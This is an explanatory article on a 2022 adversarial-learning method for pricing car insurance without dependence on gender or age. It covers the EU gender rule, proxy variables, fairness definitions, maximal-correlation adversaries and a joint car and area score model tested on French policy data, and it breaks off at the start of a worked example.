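# Fair insurance pricing via adversarial learning: the 2022 model of Grari, Charpentier, Lamprier and Detyniecki

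## What problem does the paper address, and where did it appear?

*A fair pricing model via adversarial learning* is a 2022 paper in actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance, by Vincent Grari, Arthur Charpentier, Sylvain Lamprier and Marcin Detyniecki. They propose a way to price car insurance so that the price does not depend on a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and cannot be used to infer it. They train the pricing model against an adversary, a second model trained to predict the attribute from the price. Such a method is useful to European insurers because, since December 2012, they may not charge men and women different prices because of their sex, but a pricing model without access to gender can still reproduce part of the old difference through other variables in the data.

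### The pure premium and the sorting of customers

An insurance price starts from the pure premium, which is the expected claims cost of a policy over its term, before expenses and profit. If Y is the claims cost and X the characteristics the insurer records, the pure premium of a customer with characteristics x is E[Y | X = x], the average cost of customers with those characteristics. Actuaries often estimate it in two parts, the expected number of claims and the expected cost of a claim. If the number and size of claims are independent, a driver with 0.08 expected claims a year, at an expected 2,500 euros each, has a pure premium of 200 euros. Grari and colleagues apply their method to claim counts, claim costs and the simpler question of whether a driver will claim at all.

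Nobody can observe a driver's expected cost, because most drivers file no claim in a given year and many claims result from bad luck. Insurers therefore group customers with similar characteristics and estimate a cost for each group, a practice known as risk classification. Actuaries call a price fair when it follows this estimate, so that riskier customers pay more.

An insurer that sorts its customers coarsely can lose money. Suppose half of its customers cost 300 euros each a year and the other half cost 900. If the insurer can't tell them apart, charging everyone 600 euros covers all the claims, but it creates a cross-subsidy, because the low-cost customers pay twice what they cost and the others pay too little. If a competitor can distinguish the two groups and offers the low-cost customers a price of 400 euros, they leave, and the first insurer keeps the customers who cost 900 euros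 and pay 600. It then has to raise its price, which drives out any remaining low-cost customers. Economists call this process adverse selection.

Researchers disagree about how much adverse selection matters in practice. In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) cite several sceptics, including David Hemenway, who argued in 1990 that low-risk people are just as likely to be keen buyers of insurance. Compulsory cover also weakens the effect. In Germany, as in many other countries, every car must have liability insurance, so a low-risk driver who dislikes the price can change insurer but cannot drop the cover. Insurers still compete, however, so they still have an incentive to sort customers by risk as finely as the law permits.

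### The European rule on gender

*Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) bars insurers from charging individuals different premiums based on sex, but its original text let member states opt out where accurate data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that opt-out on 1 March 2011, in a case involving the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats. The ban has applied without exception to new contracts since 21 December 2012.

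The European Commission's *Factsheet* (2012) illustrates the change with two 18-year-olds who drive the same type of car. John pays 1,200 euros a year and Mary 900. Under the new rule both pay the same, so her premium rises and his falls. If the old prices matched each driver's expected cost to the insurer, Mary now bears part of John's cost. The rule thus introduces, for the sake of equal treatment, the kind of cross-subsidy that risk classification is meant to avoid.

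The reasoning behind such rules is older than the directive. In a summary of the paper written under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Grari (2022) cites a 1978 US Supreme Court decision. The court accepted that women as a class outlive men, but held that this could not justify disadvantaging an individual woman to whom the generalisation does not apply. Actuaries, however, price by class, because they can learn only about the class from the data.

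### Why deleting gender does not remove it

Deleting the gender column and refitting the model, the obvious way to comply, leaves in proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about the sensitive attribute. Grari's examples are a policyholder's height, type of car and occupation, and the paper adds the car's colour. Colour may reveal little about the owner by itself but can reveal a good deal when combined with the car's model and the owner's occupation.

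A short calculation shows how a proxy works. Write S for gender and μ(x, s) for the expected cost of a customer with characteristics x and gender s. A model fitted without S estimates

E[Y | X = x] = Σₛ μ(x, s) · P(S = s | X = x).

The last factor is the probability of each gender given the customer's other characteristics. A model fitted as closely as possible to the claims data includes this inference even if nobody programs it in.

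Suppose that men cost an insurer 600 euros a year and women 400, whatever car they drive, and that half the customers are men. Half the cars are powerful and half are small, and men own 80 per cent of the powerful cars and 20 per cent of the small ones. Under the best model without gender, customers pay 560 euros for a powerful car (0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400) and 440 for a small one. Men then pay 536 euros on average and women 464. Removing gender narrows the gap from 200 euros to 72, but a woman with a powerful car now pays 160 euros more than she costs.

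Real cars are harder to judge because engine power may well affect accident risk and also indicate who is driving. Aseervatham and colleagues compared men's and women's cars using about 37,700 liability policies from a German insurer's 2011 portfolio, each with a single permitted driver. The men's cars averaged 83.7 kilowatts and the women's 68.2. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, the gap was wider, with averages of 78.0 for men and 58.6 for women.

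They then compared two ways of pricing without gender. The first, standard in the industry, leaves the variable out. The second, a benchmark that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011, fits the model with gender included, so that the estimated effect of engine power excludes the effect of gender, and then averages the gender effect over the whole portfolio. (The discrimination-free price in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), uses the same kind of averaging.) The two methods gave nearly the same prices for most ages, but their prices differed for young and old drivers, and most of all for young women.

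So the proxy effect in ordinary car insurance was real but local, at least in this portfolio and with a fairly short list of rating variables. The researchers also used the premiums the insurer charged rather than claims. But they found that adjustments to the pricing formula could easily strengthen the effect. This matters for the models Grari and colleagues have in mind, because insurers often draw on more than a hundred external variables about cars and neighbourhoods, and a flexible model can combine them in many ways.

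European law allows insurers to use factors that correlate with gender as long as these are "true risk factors in their own right", according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). Engine size qualifies, even though men on average drive more powerful cars, but the driver's size or weight does not. The guidelines give no quantitative method for deciding which factors qualify, and an engine-power coefficient in a fitted model can combine the effect of engine power itself with an effect of gender picked up through correlation.

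Deleting the proxies too would discard real information about risk, and it might not work. Grari and colleagues point out that after an insurer removes every location variable, age or car brand can still carry information about where a customer lives. They instead keep the permitted variables in the model and impose the fairness requirement on the price it produces.

### Two definitions of a fair price

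That requirement needs an exact definition. Grari notes that researchers have listed more than twenty fairness criteria, and the paper uses two of them. In both, Ŷ is the model's prediction, which may be a price, a number of claims or the probability of a claim. For simplicity, the examples below treat it as a price.

Demographic parity holds when the predicted price is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute:

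P(Ŷ ≤ y | S) = P(Ŷ ≤ y) for every y.

For any given price, the same share of men as of women must pay less, which is a stricter condition than equal averages. If every woman paid 500 euros, while half the men paid 300 and the other half 700, the averages would match, but a bill for 300 euros would show that the customer was a man. Equal averages are enough for a yes-or-no prediction, because the average then determines the whole distribution. Prices and claim counts can have different distributions even when their averages match, which is one reason the authors need a more demanding measure of dependence than a comparison of means.

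Equalized odds holds when the predicted price is independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same actual claims:

P(Ŷ ≤ y | S, Y) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | Y) for every y.

For claim counts, the authors check this separately among customers with no claim, with one claim, and with two or more.

The two definitions can differ widely when the protected attribute is age. Suppose that 20 per cent of young drivers and 10 per cent of old drivers file a claim in a year. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of prices for both age groups, even though the young claim twice as often. Equalized odds requires young and old drivers who do not claim to face the same distribution of prices, and likewise for those who do. The overall averages may still differ, because a larger share of the young claim. If the average predicted price were 550 euros for drivers who go on to claim and 450 euros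 for those who do not, the young would pay 470 euros on average and the old 460.

That gap of 10 euros is small next to a twofold difference in claims. It equals the difference in claim rates (0.10) times the difference in average price between claimants and non-claimants (100 euros), and this price difference is usually modest because accidents are hard to predict. Equalized odds compares people with the same claims, even if their risks differ, so a careful driver who had one unlucky accident is grouped with a reckless driver who had one. In car insurance, equalized odds therefore allows smaller differences in average price between groups than its wording might suggest.

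Neither definition requires the price to be accurate. An insurer that charged everyone 500 euros would satisfy both, but low-risk customers would again subsidize high-risk ones, as in an undivided pool. Grari and colleagues therefore try to make the price independent of the sensitive attribute while keeping as much as possible of its power to predict claims. Grari argues that general-purpose fairness algorithms can give up too much of that power in insurance because of the way insurers build their prices. Insurers usually condense the many vehicle and location variables into a car score and an area score before fitting the final price. A correction made at the last step cannot change these scores, which may already contain many proxies for the sensitive attribute. The paper proposes training the scores and the price together.

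### The authors and the paper's history

The authors came from machine learning and insurance. In 2022 Grari was a qualified actuary and a research scientist at Sorbonne University and the insurer AXA. Lamprier was also at Sorbonne University, and Detyniecki at AXA. ISIR, the university's robotics and intelligent-systems laboratory, lists a 2022 doctoral thesis by Grari on using adversaries to reduce bias in machine learning, and several papers on fairness written with Lamprier and Detyniecki. Charpentier was a professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), a fellow of the French Institute of Actuaries and a member of the editorial board of the *ASTIN Bulletin*, a leading actuarial journal.

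Grari, Charpentier, Lamprier and Detyniecki posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 24 February 2022, and Charpentier (2022) announced it the next day in a blog post with the same title. Revised versions followed on 7 March and 26 December. The December version lists all of them except Lamprier as authors.

Actuaries heard about the work within weeks. Charpentier (2022), in *Talk at University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign*, announced a lecture there on 4 March. ASTIN (2022), the International Actuarial Association's section for non-life insurance, scheduled a webinar with Charpentier for 27 April. Both talks paired the paper with a more historical one, by Charpentier and Laurence Barry, on how far the biases of machine learning in insurance are new. The pricing paper has remained a preprint. Charpentier lists it as one, and it does not appear in ISIR's list of Grari's publications,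 which includes journal and conference papers from the same year.

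## How does the adversary remove the sensitive attribute from the price?

An ordinary pricing model learns by adjusting its parameters until its predictions come close to past claims. Adversarial training adds a penalty that grows as the adversary gets better at predicting the sensitive attribute from the price.

### The simple adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, proposed the version from which Grari, Charpentier and colleagues start. Write h for the pricing model and f for the adversary, whose only input is the price h(X). Both models work on a single objective:

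min over h, max over f: L_Y(h(X), Y) − λ · L_S(f(h(X)), S).

L_Y measures how far the price is from the actual claims, and L_S measures how far the adversary's prediction is from the customer's actual attribute. The adversary cannot change L_Y, so it maximises the expression by making its error, L_S, as small as possible. The pricing model minimises the expression by predicting claims well while keeping the adversary's error large.

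The fairness weight λ sets how much accuracy the pricing model will give up to remove the sensitive attribute from the price. At λ = 0 the adversary has no effect, so the result is an ordinary pricing model. At a very large λ accuracy hardly counts, so charging everyone the same price does as well as any other solution, because a constant price contains no information about the customer. Useful values lie in between, and the insurer has to find one by trying several.

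### Why age needs a stronger adversary

For a categorical attribute S, such as gender, Zhang and colleagues proved that the price is independent of S if even the best possible adversary predicts S from the price no better than a guess based on how common each category is.

For a continuous attribute such as age, an adversary usually minimises squared error, which gives a weaker guarantee. The best prediction under squared error is the conditional average, E[S | price]. Once this equals E[S] at every price, the adversary can do no better than predict the overall average, and training against it no longer pushes the pricing model to change. But the price can still depend on age even when the average age is the same at every price.

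Suppose that equal numbers of drivers are 20, 40, 60 and 80 years old, and that S is a driver's age minus the average of 50, in decades. S is then −3, −1, 1 or 3. Drivers at −1 and 1 pay 100 euros, and drivers at −3 and 3 pay 200. The average of S is 0 in both price groups, so the adversary's best prediction is 0 for everyone. Its mean squared error is 5, the variance of S, which is the same as without any information about prices. Yet the absolute value of S determines the price. Drivers aged 20 or 80 pay twice as much as the others, and a bill for 200 euros shows that the driver is one of those two ages.

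This problem does not arise with gender. If S is 1 for men and 0 for women, E[S | price] is the share of men among customers who pay that price. If that share is the same at every price, the price is independent of gender. The argument for a stronger adversary therefore depends on attributes such as age or place of residence.

### Maximal correlation

The stronger adversary uses maximal correlation, also known as HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi. It is the highest correlation obtainable between any transformations of two variables:

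HGR(U, V) = max over f, g of corr(f(U), g(V)).

Here corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and f and g can be any functions whose outputs have a finite, positive variance. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if the variables are independent, and 1 if some transformation of U always equals some transformation of V. For two jointly normal variables, it is the absolute value of their ordinary correlation.

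In the age example, the ordinary correlation is 0 because the contributions of the drivers at −3 and 3 cancel out. The transformed price (price − 150)/50 is −1 for the lower price and 1 for the higher one. The transformed attribute (S² − 5)/4 is −1 for drivers at −1 and 1, and 1 for drivers at −3 and 3. These two variables are equal for every driver, so the maximal correlation is 1.

The simple adversary misses this because it can transform only the price. Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues proved in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) that if g must be linear, the best f is E[S | price], up to shift and scale. A squared-error adversary therefore detects exactly as much dependence as maximal correlation does when S is left untransformed.

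They also showed that the blind spot remains when the symmetry is imperfect. In their example, one variable reveals the square of a normally distributed attribute but not the attribute's sign, so the maximal correlation is 1. If the attribute has a mean of zero, a squared-error adversary detects no correlation. If the mean is a tenth of a standard deviation from zero, the correlation it can detect is at most about 0.14 by their formula.

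Nobody can search through all possible functions. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, therefore estimated maximal correlation with two neural networks, one that transforms the price and one that transforms S. The objective becomes

min over h, max over f, g: L_Y(h(X), Y) + λ · E[f̂(h(X)) · ĝ(S)].

The hats mark outputs rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of their product is a correlation. The minus sign has become a plus because the adversary now maximises a correlation instead of minimising an error.

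Grari and colleagues tested the method on simulated household insurance data, with the policyholder's age as the sensitive attribute. They made the home's floor area depend on age along a curve, chosen so that the linear correlation between the two was 0.00. An ordinary neural network produced prices that clearly varied with age, although their linear correlation with age was close to 0. After adversarial training, the average price was almost the same at every age, about 226 euros, and the mean squared error was about 10 per cent higher.

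### One round of training

Each round uses a batch of past customers for whom the insurer has the permitted variables X, the attribute S and the claims Y.

1. The pricing model computes a price for each customer. One adversary network transforms the prices, and the other transforms the values of S.
2. The algorithm subtracts the batch average from each network's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Without this step, the networks could raise the average product just by producing larger numbers.
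3. While the pricing model stays fixed, the two networks take several steps of gradient ascent, which are small parameter changes in the direction that raises the correlation fastest.
4. While the networks stay fixed, the pricing model takes one step of gradient descent, to lower the sum of its pricing error and λ times the correlation.

The age example shows why one ascent step may not be enough. Suppose the network for S has so far learned only to return S. The measured correlation is 0, so the pricing model receives no penalty for a price that follows age exactly. The penalty appears only once the network's output starts to resemble S². Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues took a single ascent step per round in their 2020 work. In the pricing paper, Grari, Charpentier, Lamprier and Detyniecki take several, and they say this makes learning much more stable.

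Only the adversary uses S, and the insurer needs the adversary only during training. The insurer must therefore know the gender of the customers in its training data, but it can quote a price for a new customer without knowing their gender, by computing h(x) from the permitted variables.

A pricing model that doesn't receive S also has fewer ways to correct for it. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the model received a binary attribute r and a measurement u that tended to be one unit higher when r was 1. Without an adversary, the model's score was roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary, it was roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, so the negative weight on r offset the extra unit of u. A model that received only u could not make this correction, because any score that rises with u is higher on average when r is 1. An insurer that may not use gender in its prices has to look for combinations of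 the permitted variables that predict claims but not gender, and there may be few of them.

### Equalized odds for claim counts

Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of S only among people with the same actual claims, so the adversary should not be rewarded for predicting S from the claims alone. Zhang and colleagues handled this by giving the adversary the true outcome as well as the prediction. They tested this method on US census data, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Without the adversary, the model wrongly predicted a high income for 2.5 per cent of the lower-earning women and 9.2 per cent of the lower-earning men. Adding the adversary changed these rates to 6.5 and 7.0 per cent and reduced overall accuracy from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent.

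For claim counts, Grari, Charpentier and colleagues instead divide the customers into those with no claim, one claim, and two or more. Each group has its own pair of adversary networks and its own fairness weight, and the penalty is the average over the three groups:

(1/3) · Σ λᵧ · E[f̂ᵧ(h(X)) · ĝᵧ(S) | Y = y], for y = 0, 1 and 2+.

If the maximal correlation is zero in every group, the price is independent of S among customers with the same number of claims. The exception is the last group, which pools customers with two or more claims, so the price is independent of S across that group but not necessarily at each number of claims within it. The separate weights let the insurer penalise dependence more heavily in the small groups, where a single penalty over the whole portfolio would have little effect. In one of the paper's datasets, 87.7 per cent of policies had no claim, 10.4 per cent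 had one and 1.9 per cent had more.

The small groups also make estimation harder. A random batch of 500 policies from that dataset would contain only nine or ten with two or more claims, which is very little data for learning two transformations.

### Can a poor adversary make a biased price look fair?

The penalty covers only the dependence that the adversary detects. If the adversary's networks are too small or trained too briefly, the estimated correlation can approach zero while the price still depends on S.

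Researchers have repeatedly observed this failure in a related setting, where the adversary acts on a representation, the list of numbers a network computes on the way to its output. In *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev ran adversarial training on simulated data with 100 random seeds. Training rarely found a fair representation, although there was one from which nobody could have predicted the attribute better than a coin toss. According to *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), a new classifier could recover the attribute even when it had the same design as the adversary used in training, which suggests that training had hidden the information from that particular adversary without removing it.

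The problem still appears in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), where the correlation between the adversary's predictions and the true attribute fell during training, but a plain logistic regression fitted afterwards recovered much of the attribute. According to the paper, this is more likely when the adversary has limited capacity or when the attribute is correlated with the outcome. The second condition holds in insurance whenever the groups differ in their claims.

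A single price, however, has less room for hidden information than a long list of numbers. An insurer that knows its customers' gender can also check the result without an adversary by comparing the distributions of men's and women's prices. Age is harder to check. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) point out in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* that a continuous attribute may have at most one observation at each value, so there may be no group of people with the same value to compare.

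The estimate can also be too high, as Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) explain in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*. If every customer in a sample pays a different price, some function maps each price to the age of the customer who pays it. The correlation in the sample is then 1, even if price and age are unrelated. Limiting the size of the neural networks reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

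Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, compared the neural estimator with their own method, which uses polynomials as the transformations. The neural estimates varied widely across 30 random seeds. On noisy points around a circle, the estimator overestimated the true correlation, and the transformations it learned performed poorly on new points from the same distribution.

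They then trained prediction models with an upper limit on the maximal correlation between the prediction and a continuous attribute. With the neural estimator, the models stayed within the limit on two of three datasets, both in training and on held-out data. On the third, which covers about 2,000 American communities, the limit was 0.30, and the estimate was 0.30 in training but 0.46 on held-out data. The polynomial method also exceeded the limit there, at 0.37, so the small sample probably explains part of the gap. Each method's results were also measured with its own estimator, and some of the 0.46 may be overestimation. Still, the group with two or more claims in the insurance dataset above is about as small, at roughly 1,900 policies out of 100,000.

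If the adversary overestimates how much the price depends on the sensitive attribute, the pricing model becomes less accurate because it discards useful information to remove a dependence that isn't there. An overestimate alone does not make a biased price look fair, but an adversary that has fitted the noise in its training data may also miss the pattern that recurs among new customers. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a gap in fairness between training data and new data for every fairness method it tested on COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records. The gap was largest when data were scarce.

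Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues proved that, with suitable networks and enough data, the neural estimate comes as close as desired to the true maximal correlation. But the theorem does not establish how much data is enough, and it assumes that training finds the best transformations the networks can represent. Kong and colleagues consider accurate estimation for continuous attributes an unsolved problem. They propose a different measure, based on the average distance between the distribution at each value of S and the overall distribution, and prove how fast its estimation error shrinks as the sample grows.

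Different estimators can also give very different values for the same model. When Grari, Ruf and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime with little dependence on a community's ethnic composition, their neural estimate of the remaining maximal correlation was 0.36. An estimate based on smoothed densities was 0.10, and one based on random projections was 0.17. They concluded that none of these measures was fully reliable and added a simpler one, FairQuant. It sorts people by S into 50 groups of equal size and averages the absolute gaps between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean.

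In the age example, FairQuant with four groups instead of 50 would be 50 euros, so it detects the bias that the simple adversary misses. It also reflects the size of the price differences, which maximal correlation ignores, as Giuliani and colleagues note. If the drivers at −3 and 3 paid 101 euros instead of 200, the maximal correlation would still be 1, but FairQuant would drop to 50 cents. But FairQuant compares only averages, so it misses differences between groups whose prices have the same average but a different spread.

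The choice of estimator already matters in practice in insurance research. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) uses the smoothed-density method to estimate maximal correlation. In tests by Giuliani and Lombardi, this method often underestimated the true value, so a low estimate is weak evidence that a price is fair.

An insurer can guard against both kinds of error with a separate test after training. It can freeze the pricing model, fit a new and larger adversary, and measure the correlation on customers whose data neither model has used. It can then repeat the test with S shuffled at random among the customers to see how much correlation the test finds when there is none.

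## Does training the whole pricing model together preserve more accuracy?

An adversary can change only the parts of a pricing model that the insurer trains against it. In the usual two-step pricing, insurers fix the car and area scores before they fit the final price, so the adversary cannot change those scores. Grari, Charpentier and colleagues argued in 2022 that this wastes accuracy and proposed a joint model that trains the scores and the price together. In their experiments, the joint model predicted claims better than two-step pricing at every level of fairness. It is less clear how much of that lead has to do with fairness.

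### How insurers build the scores

Actuaries usually fit prices with a generalised linear model (GLM), a form of regression that gives each characteristic its own weight. One attraction is that the predicted claims add up to the actual claims in the training data, so premiums cover losses overall. But GLMs cope badly with variables that have thousands of categories, such as postcodes or car models, because many of the categories contain few claims. Insurers therefore condense this information in stages:

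1. They fit a model that predicts claims from the policyholder's own details, such as age and occupation. These details are X_p.
2. They calculate the residuals, which are the differences between the actual claims and these predictions. They fit one model that predicts the residuals from the car variables X_c, and another that predicts them from the area variables X_g. The outputs are the car score C and the area score G.
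3. They fit the final price, h(X_p, C, G).

Actuaries often smooth the area score across neighbouring places and sort both scores into a few risk levels before the last stage. The procedure also lets an insurer quote a price in a town where it has never had a customer, because it can compute the area score from outside data such as the local crime rate.

### Why a fixed score is hard to correct

The simplest way to make this price fair is to add the adversary at the last stage:

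min over h, max over f, g: L_Y(h(X_p, C, G), Y) + λ · E[f̂(h(X_p, C, G)) · ĝ(S)].

Training changes h but leaves C and G unchanged. Grari, Charpentier and colleagues warn that if h is a GLM and a score depends strongly on the sensitive attribute, the score's weight "may tend towards 0". The price then loses the score's legitimate information about risk along with the bias. In the summary of the paper, Grari calls such a score "unfairly neutralized".

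For example, suppose a driver costs 500 + 100a + 100s euros a year, where a is 1 for aggressive drivers and −1 for calm ones, and s is 1 for men and −1 for women. All four combinations are equally common. The insurer observes neither a nor s, but it knows the car's power, which equals a + s, and its body type, which equals s. The policyholder's details contain no useful information.

The first model predicts 500 euros for everyone, which leaves residuals of 100a + 100s. These equal 100 times the car's power, so the car score is 100 × power and ignores body type. Without a fairness penalty, the final price matches every driver's cost. A strong penalty can change only the weight on the score. Because the score averages 100 for men and −100 for women, any weight other than zero gives the two groups different average prices. The weight therefore falls to zero, everyone pays 500 euros, and the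 mean squared error is 20,000. A more flexible final model would do no better in this case.

If the insurer could still change the score, it could use 100 × (power − body type), which equals 100a. Aggressive drivers of either sex would then pay 600 euros and calm drivers 400. The mean squared error would be 10,000, all from the cost difference between men and women that the fairness condition keeps out of the price.

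Real proxies are noisier than this body type, so a retrained score would recover only part of the lost information. Two-step pricing also works better if the policyholder's details include a proxy for gender. If occupation revealed s, the final model could keep the biased car score and subtract 100 times s from it. The paper's argument is therefore strongest when the information needed for the correction is in the car or area data but not in the scores.

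### The joint model

The joint model replaces the separate score models with two neural networks, c for the car and γ for the area. Such networks are called encoders because they condense many variables into a few numbers. The objective becomes

min over c, γ, h, max over f, g: L_Y(Ŷ, Y) + λ · E[f̂(Ŷ) · ĝ(S)], where Ŷ = h(X_p, γ(X_g), c(X_c)).

Each round of training works as before, except that the gradient-descent step now updates both encoders as well as the final model. If a car score raises the penalty, training can change how the encoder combines power, value and weight, without having to shrink the whole score. The final model can still be a GLM. Each score can also consist of several numbers, which gives the final model more information than a single conventional score.

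Grari, Charpentier and colleagues print this objective, their equation 14, with ĝ(X_p) in place of ĝ(S). As printed, the formula would penalise a price for depending on the policyholder's age or occupation. This must be a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the correlation between the prediction and S, and the corresponding formula for equalized odds correctly uses S.

The authors call their design an autoencoder, which normally means a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, but their objective has no reconstruction term. The encoders learn only what helps to predict claims without raising the penalty, so the car score summarises the car's risk rather than its features in general. By contrast, principal component analysis, a common way to condense many variables into a few, summarises the variables without regard to claims.

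The penalty applies to the price and affects the scores only through the price. If the final model ignores the car score, changing that score changes neither the price nor the penalty, so the penalty cannot remove bias from it. Grari, Charpentier and colleagues maintain that their method removes bias even from ignored scores, because the scores and the policyholder's details together cannot have a higher maximal correlation with S than the raw data do. But this is true of any scores computed from the raw data, including those of two-step pricing. An insurer that wanted to reuse the car score in another product would have to test it for bias separately.

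### A simulated test

The authors first tried the method on simulated car insurance, where the task was to predict whether a driver would claim. For yes-or-no predictions they measured demographic parity with the p-rule, the ratio of the positive rates in the two groups, with the smaller rate on top:

p-rule = min{ P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0), P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) }.

The p-rule is 75 per cent if a model predicts a claim for 12 per cent of men and 9 per cent of women, and 100 per cent if the two rates are equal.

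In the simulation, the chance of a claim depends on the driver's aggressiveness and inattention, which are not among the model's inputs. Gender influences the car's colour, its top speed and the average salary in the driver's area, but not the chance of a claim. Colour and top speed also reflect aggressiveness, and age reflects inattention. An ordinary model can still produce a gender gap in its predictions, because a fast car may reflect the driver's aggressiveness or gender, and the model cannot separate the two.

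The joint model was more accurate than two-step pricing at every p-rule value. As λ rose, the joint model's car score became less dependent on gender, while the two-step car score necessarily stayed as biased as before. The final two-step price also became much less dependent on the car and area scores. In the joint model, the price remained more strongly linked to the car score, even though that score was less biased. This pattern follows from the authors' argument.

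But the simulation suits the method well. Men and women are equally likely to claim, so a perfect estimate of each driver's risk would satisfy demographic parity without any penalty. Fairness and accuracy conflict here only because the model has to infer the risk from ambiguous data. The area salary, as the authors describe it, is linked to gender but not to claims. A score fitted to residuals is unlikely to preserve such a variable, whereas the joint model can use it to separate the effect of gender on top speed from that of aggressiveness. Where the groups differ in their claims, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, however the insurer trains its scores.

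### Tests on French policies

Grari, Charpentier and colleagues used two real datasets, each with 100,000 motor liability policies, from pricing competitions that the French Institute of Actuaries held in 2015 and 2017. They predicted whether a policy would have a claim, how many claims it would have, and what the claims would cost. They ran the yes-or-no task on five random splits, each with 80 per cent of the policies for training and 20 per cent for testing.

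The 2017 data are closer to the problem the paper describes. The car encoder received about a dozen variables, including make, model, engine size, weight and value, and the area encoder received more than a hundred statistics about the policyholder's municipality. In the 2015 data, the car encoder received only four variables and the area encoder only one, population density. The authors treated all other variables as policyholder details, which would include the driver's home region. The 2015 area encoder therefore had almost nothing to condense, so any benefit from training it jointly must have been small.

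In the 2022 tests, the joint model was more accurate than two-step pricing at equal fairness, though every method lost accuracy as fairness rose. The trade-off also appears outside car insurance. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) adapts adversarial training to long-term policies and reports that demographic parity often reduces accuracy by an unacceptable amount.

For the yes-or-no task on the 2015 data, the authors compared the whole distribution of predicted probabilities for men and women. Without a penalty, the distributions differed most at low probabilities. They were closer at λ = 1.1 and closer still at λ = 2.

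Accuracy is a crude measure for this task because 87.7 per cent of policies in the 2015 data had no claim, so a model that predicted "no claim" for everybody would be right that often. For claim counts and costs, the authors used other measures, including mean squared error and the Gini index, which measures how well predictions rank customers by risk.

They measured fairness in these tasks mainly with FairQuant, which averages the gaps between the mean predictions of 50 groups and the overall mean. If S is gender and there are as many men as women, the two-group version is half the gap between their mean predictions. FairQuant also falls when all predictions move towards the mean, even if they don't become less dependent on S, so a low value is impressive only if the model still distinguishes well between high and low risks.

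### Rare claims and claim costs

In the claim-count test on the 2015 data, a single penalty for demographic parity reduced bias most among customers without claims, who make up most of the data, and less in the smaller groups. Separate penalties for equalized odds brought the joint model's FairQuant close to zero in all three groups, with almost no loss of accuracy among customers without claims. With two-step pricing, FairQuant levelled off at 0.003 among customers with one claim.

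The three penalties had equal weights in this test, so the improvement did not depend on careful tuning. Each penalty is an average within its own group. Since 87.7 per cent of policies had no claim and only 1.9 per cent had two or more, a customer with two or more claims counts about 46 times as much as one with none. But the results for this smallest group are based on few people. A fifth of the portfolio would contain about 380 policies with two or more claims, and dividing them into 50 groups would leave seven or eight in each.

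As printed, the formula for this version of FairQuant compares each group's mean prediction with the mean for the full sample. A useful model predicts more claims for people who go on to claim, so the printed measure would stay above zero even if S made no difference to the predictions for those people. A sensible measure would instead use the mean among people with the same number of claims.

The joint model also predicted claim costs most accurately at every level of fairness, by both mean squared error and a deviance ratio, another measure of how well predictions fit the claims.

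### How much of the lead is due to fairness?

Grari, Charpentier and colleagues tested both pricing structures with three penalties: ordinary correlation, the simple adversary and maximal correlation, so readers can separate the effect of the structure from that of the penalty. But they compared the joint model only with forms of two-step pricing, not with the discrimination-free price of Lindholm and colleagues or with a single neural network that receives all the raw variables and is trained against the same adversary.

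The more important omission is the single network. The joint model is such a network, but with the restriction that the car and area data must pass through the scores. This restriction is useful in practice because actuaries can inspect a car score more easily than a hundred separate inputs. A comparison with the unrestricted network would have shown how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

Another difficulty is that joint training may improve predictions even without a fairness penalty. The authors cite earlier work in which area scores trained together with the price outperformed traditional methods, and they say their own model extracts more useful information about cars and areas. Suppose that the joint model explains 10 per cent of the variation in claims with no fairness penalty (λ = 0) and 7 per cent at some chosen level of fairness, while two-step pricing explains 8 and 5 per cent.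 The joint model is more accurate in both cases, but both models lose 3 percentage points. Joint training would have preserved more accuracy only if two-step pricing had lost more than 3 points.

The starting points of the curves are therefore as important as their order. Grari, Charpentier and colleagues present most results as curves of accuracy against fairness, with λ = 0 at the upper left. They report that the joint model is more accurate at all levels of fairness, but not how much more accurate it is at λ = 0. The changes in the scores suggest, as they argue, that the adversary discards more useful information in two-step pricing. But the reported results are not enough to separate the resulting loss of accuracy from the benefit of a better predictive model. They have published their Python code, so other researchers can measure the difference by running both models with and without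 the penalty on the same data splits.

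## Is a price that does not depend on gender a fair price?

Even a perfectly trained adversary enforces only the definition of fairness that the insurer has chosen. Actuaries disagree about which definition to use, and a small portfolio with known costs shows why the choice matters.

### Three prices for the same drivers

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers. Eighty per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women drive car A, and everyone else drives car B. Insuring a man costs 200 euros a year more than insuring a woman with the same car, and insuring car A costs 100 euros a year more than insuring car B, whoever drives it. The insurer is not allowed to use gender, so it has to set one price for each car.

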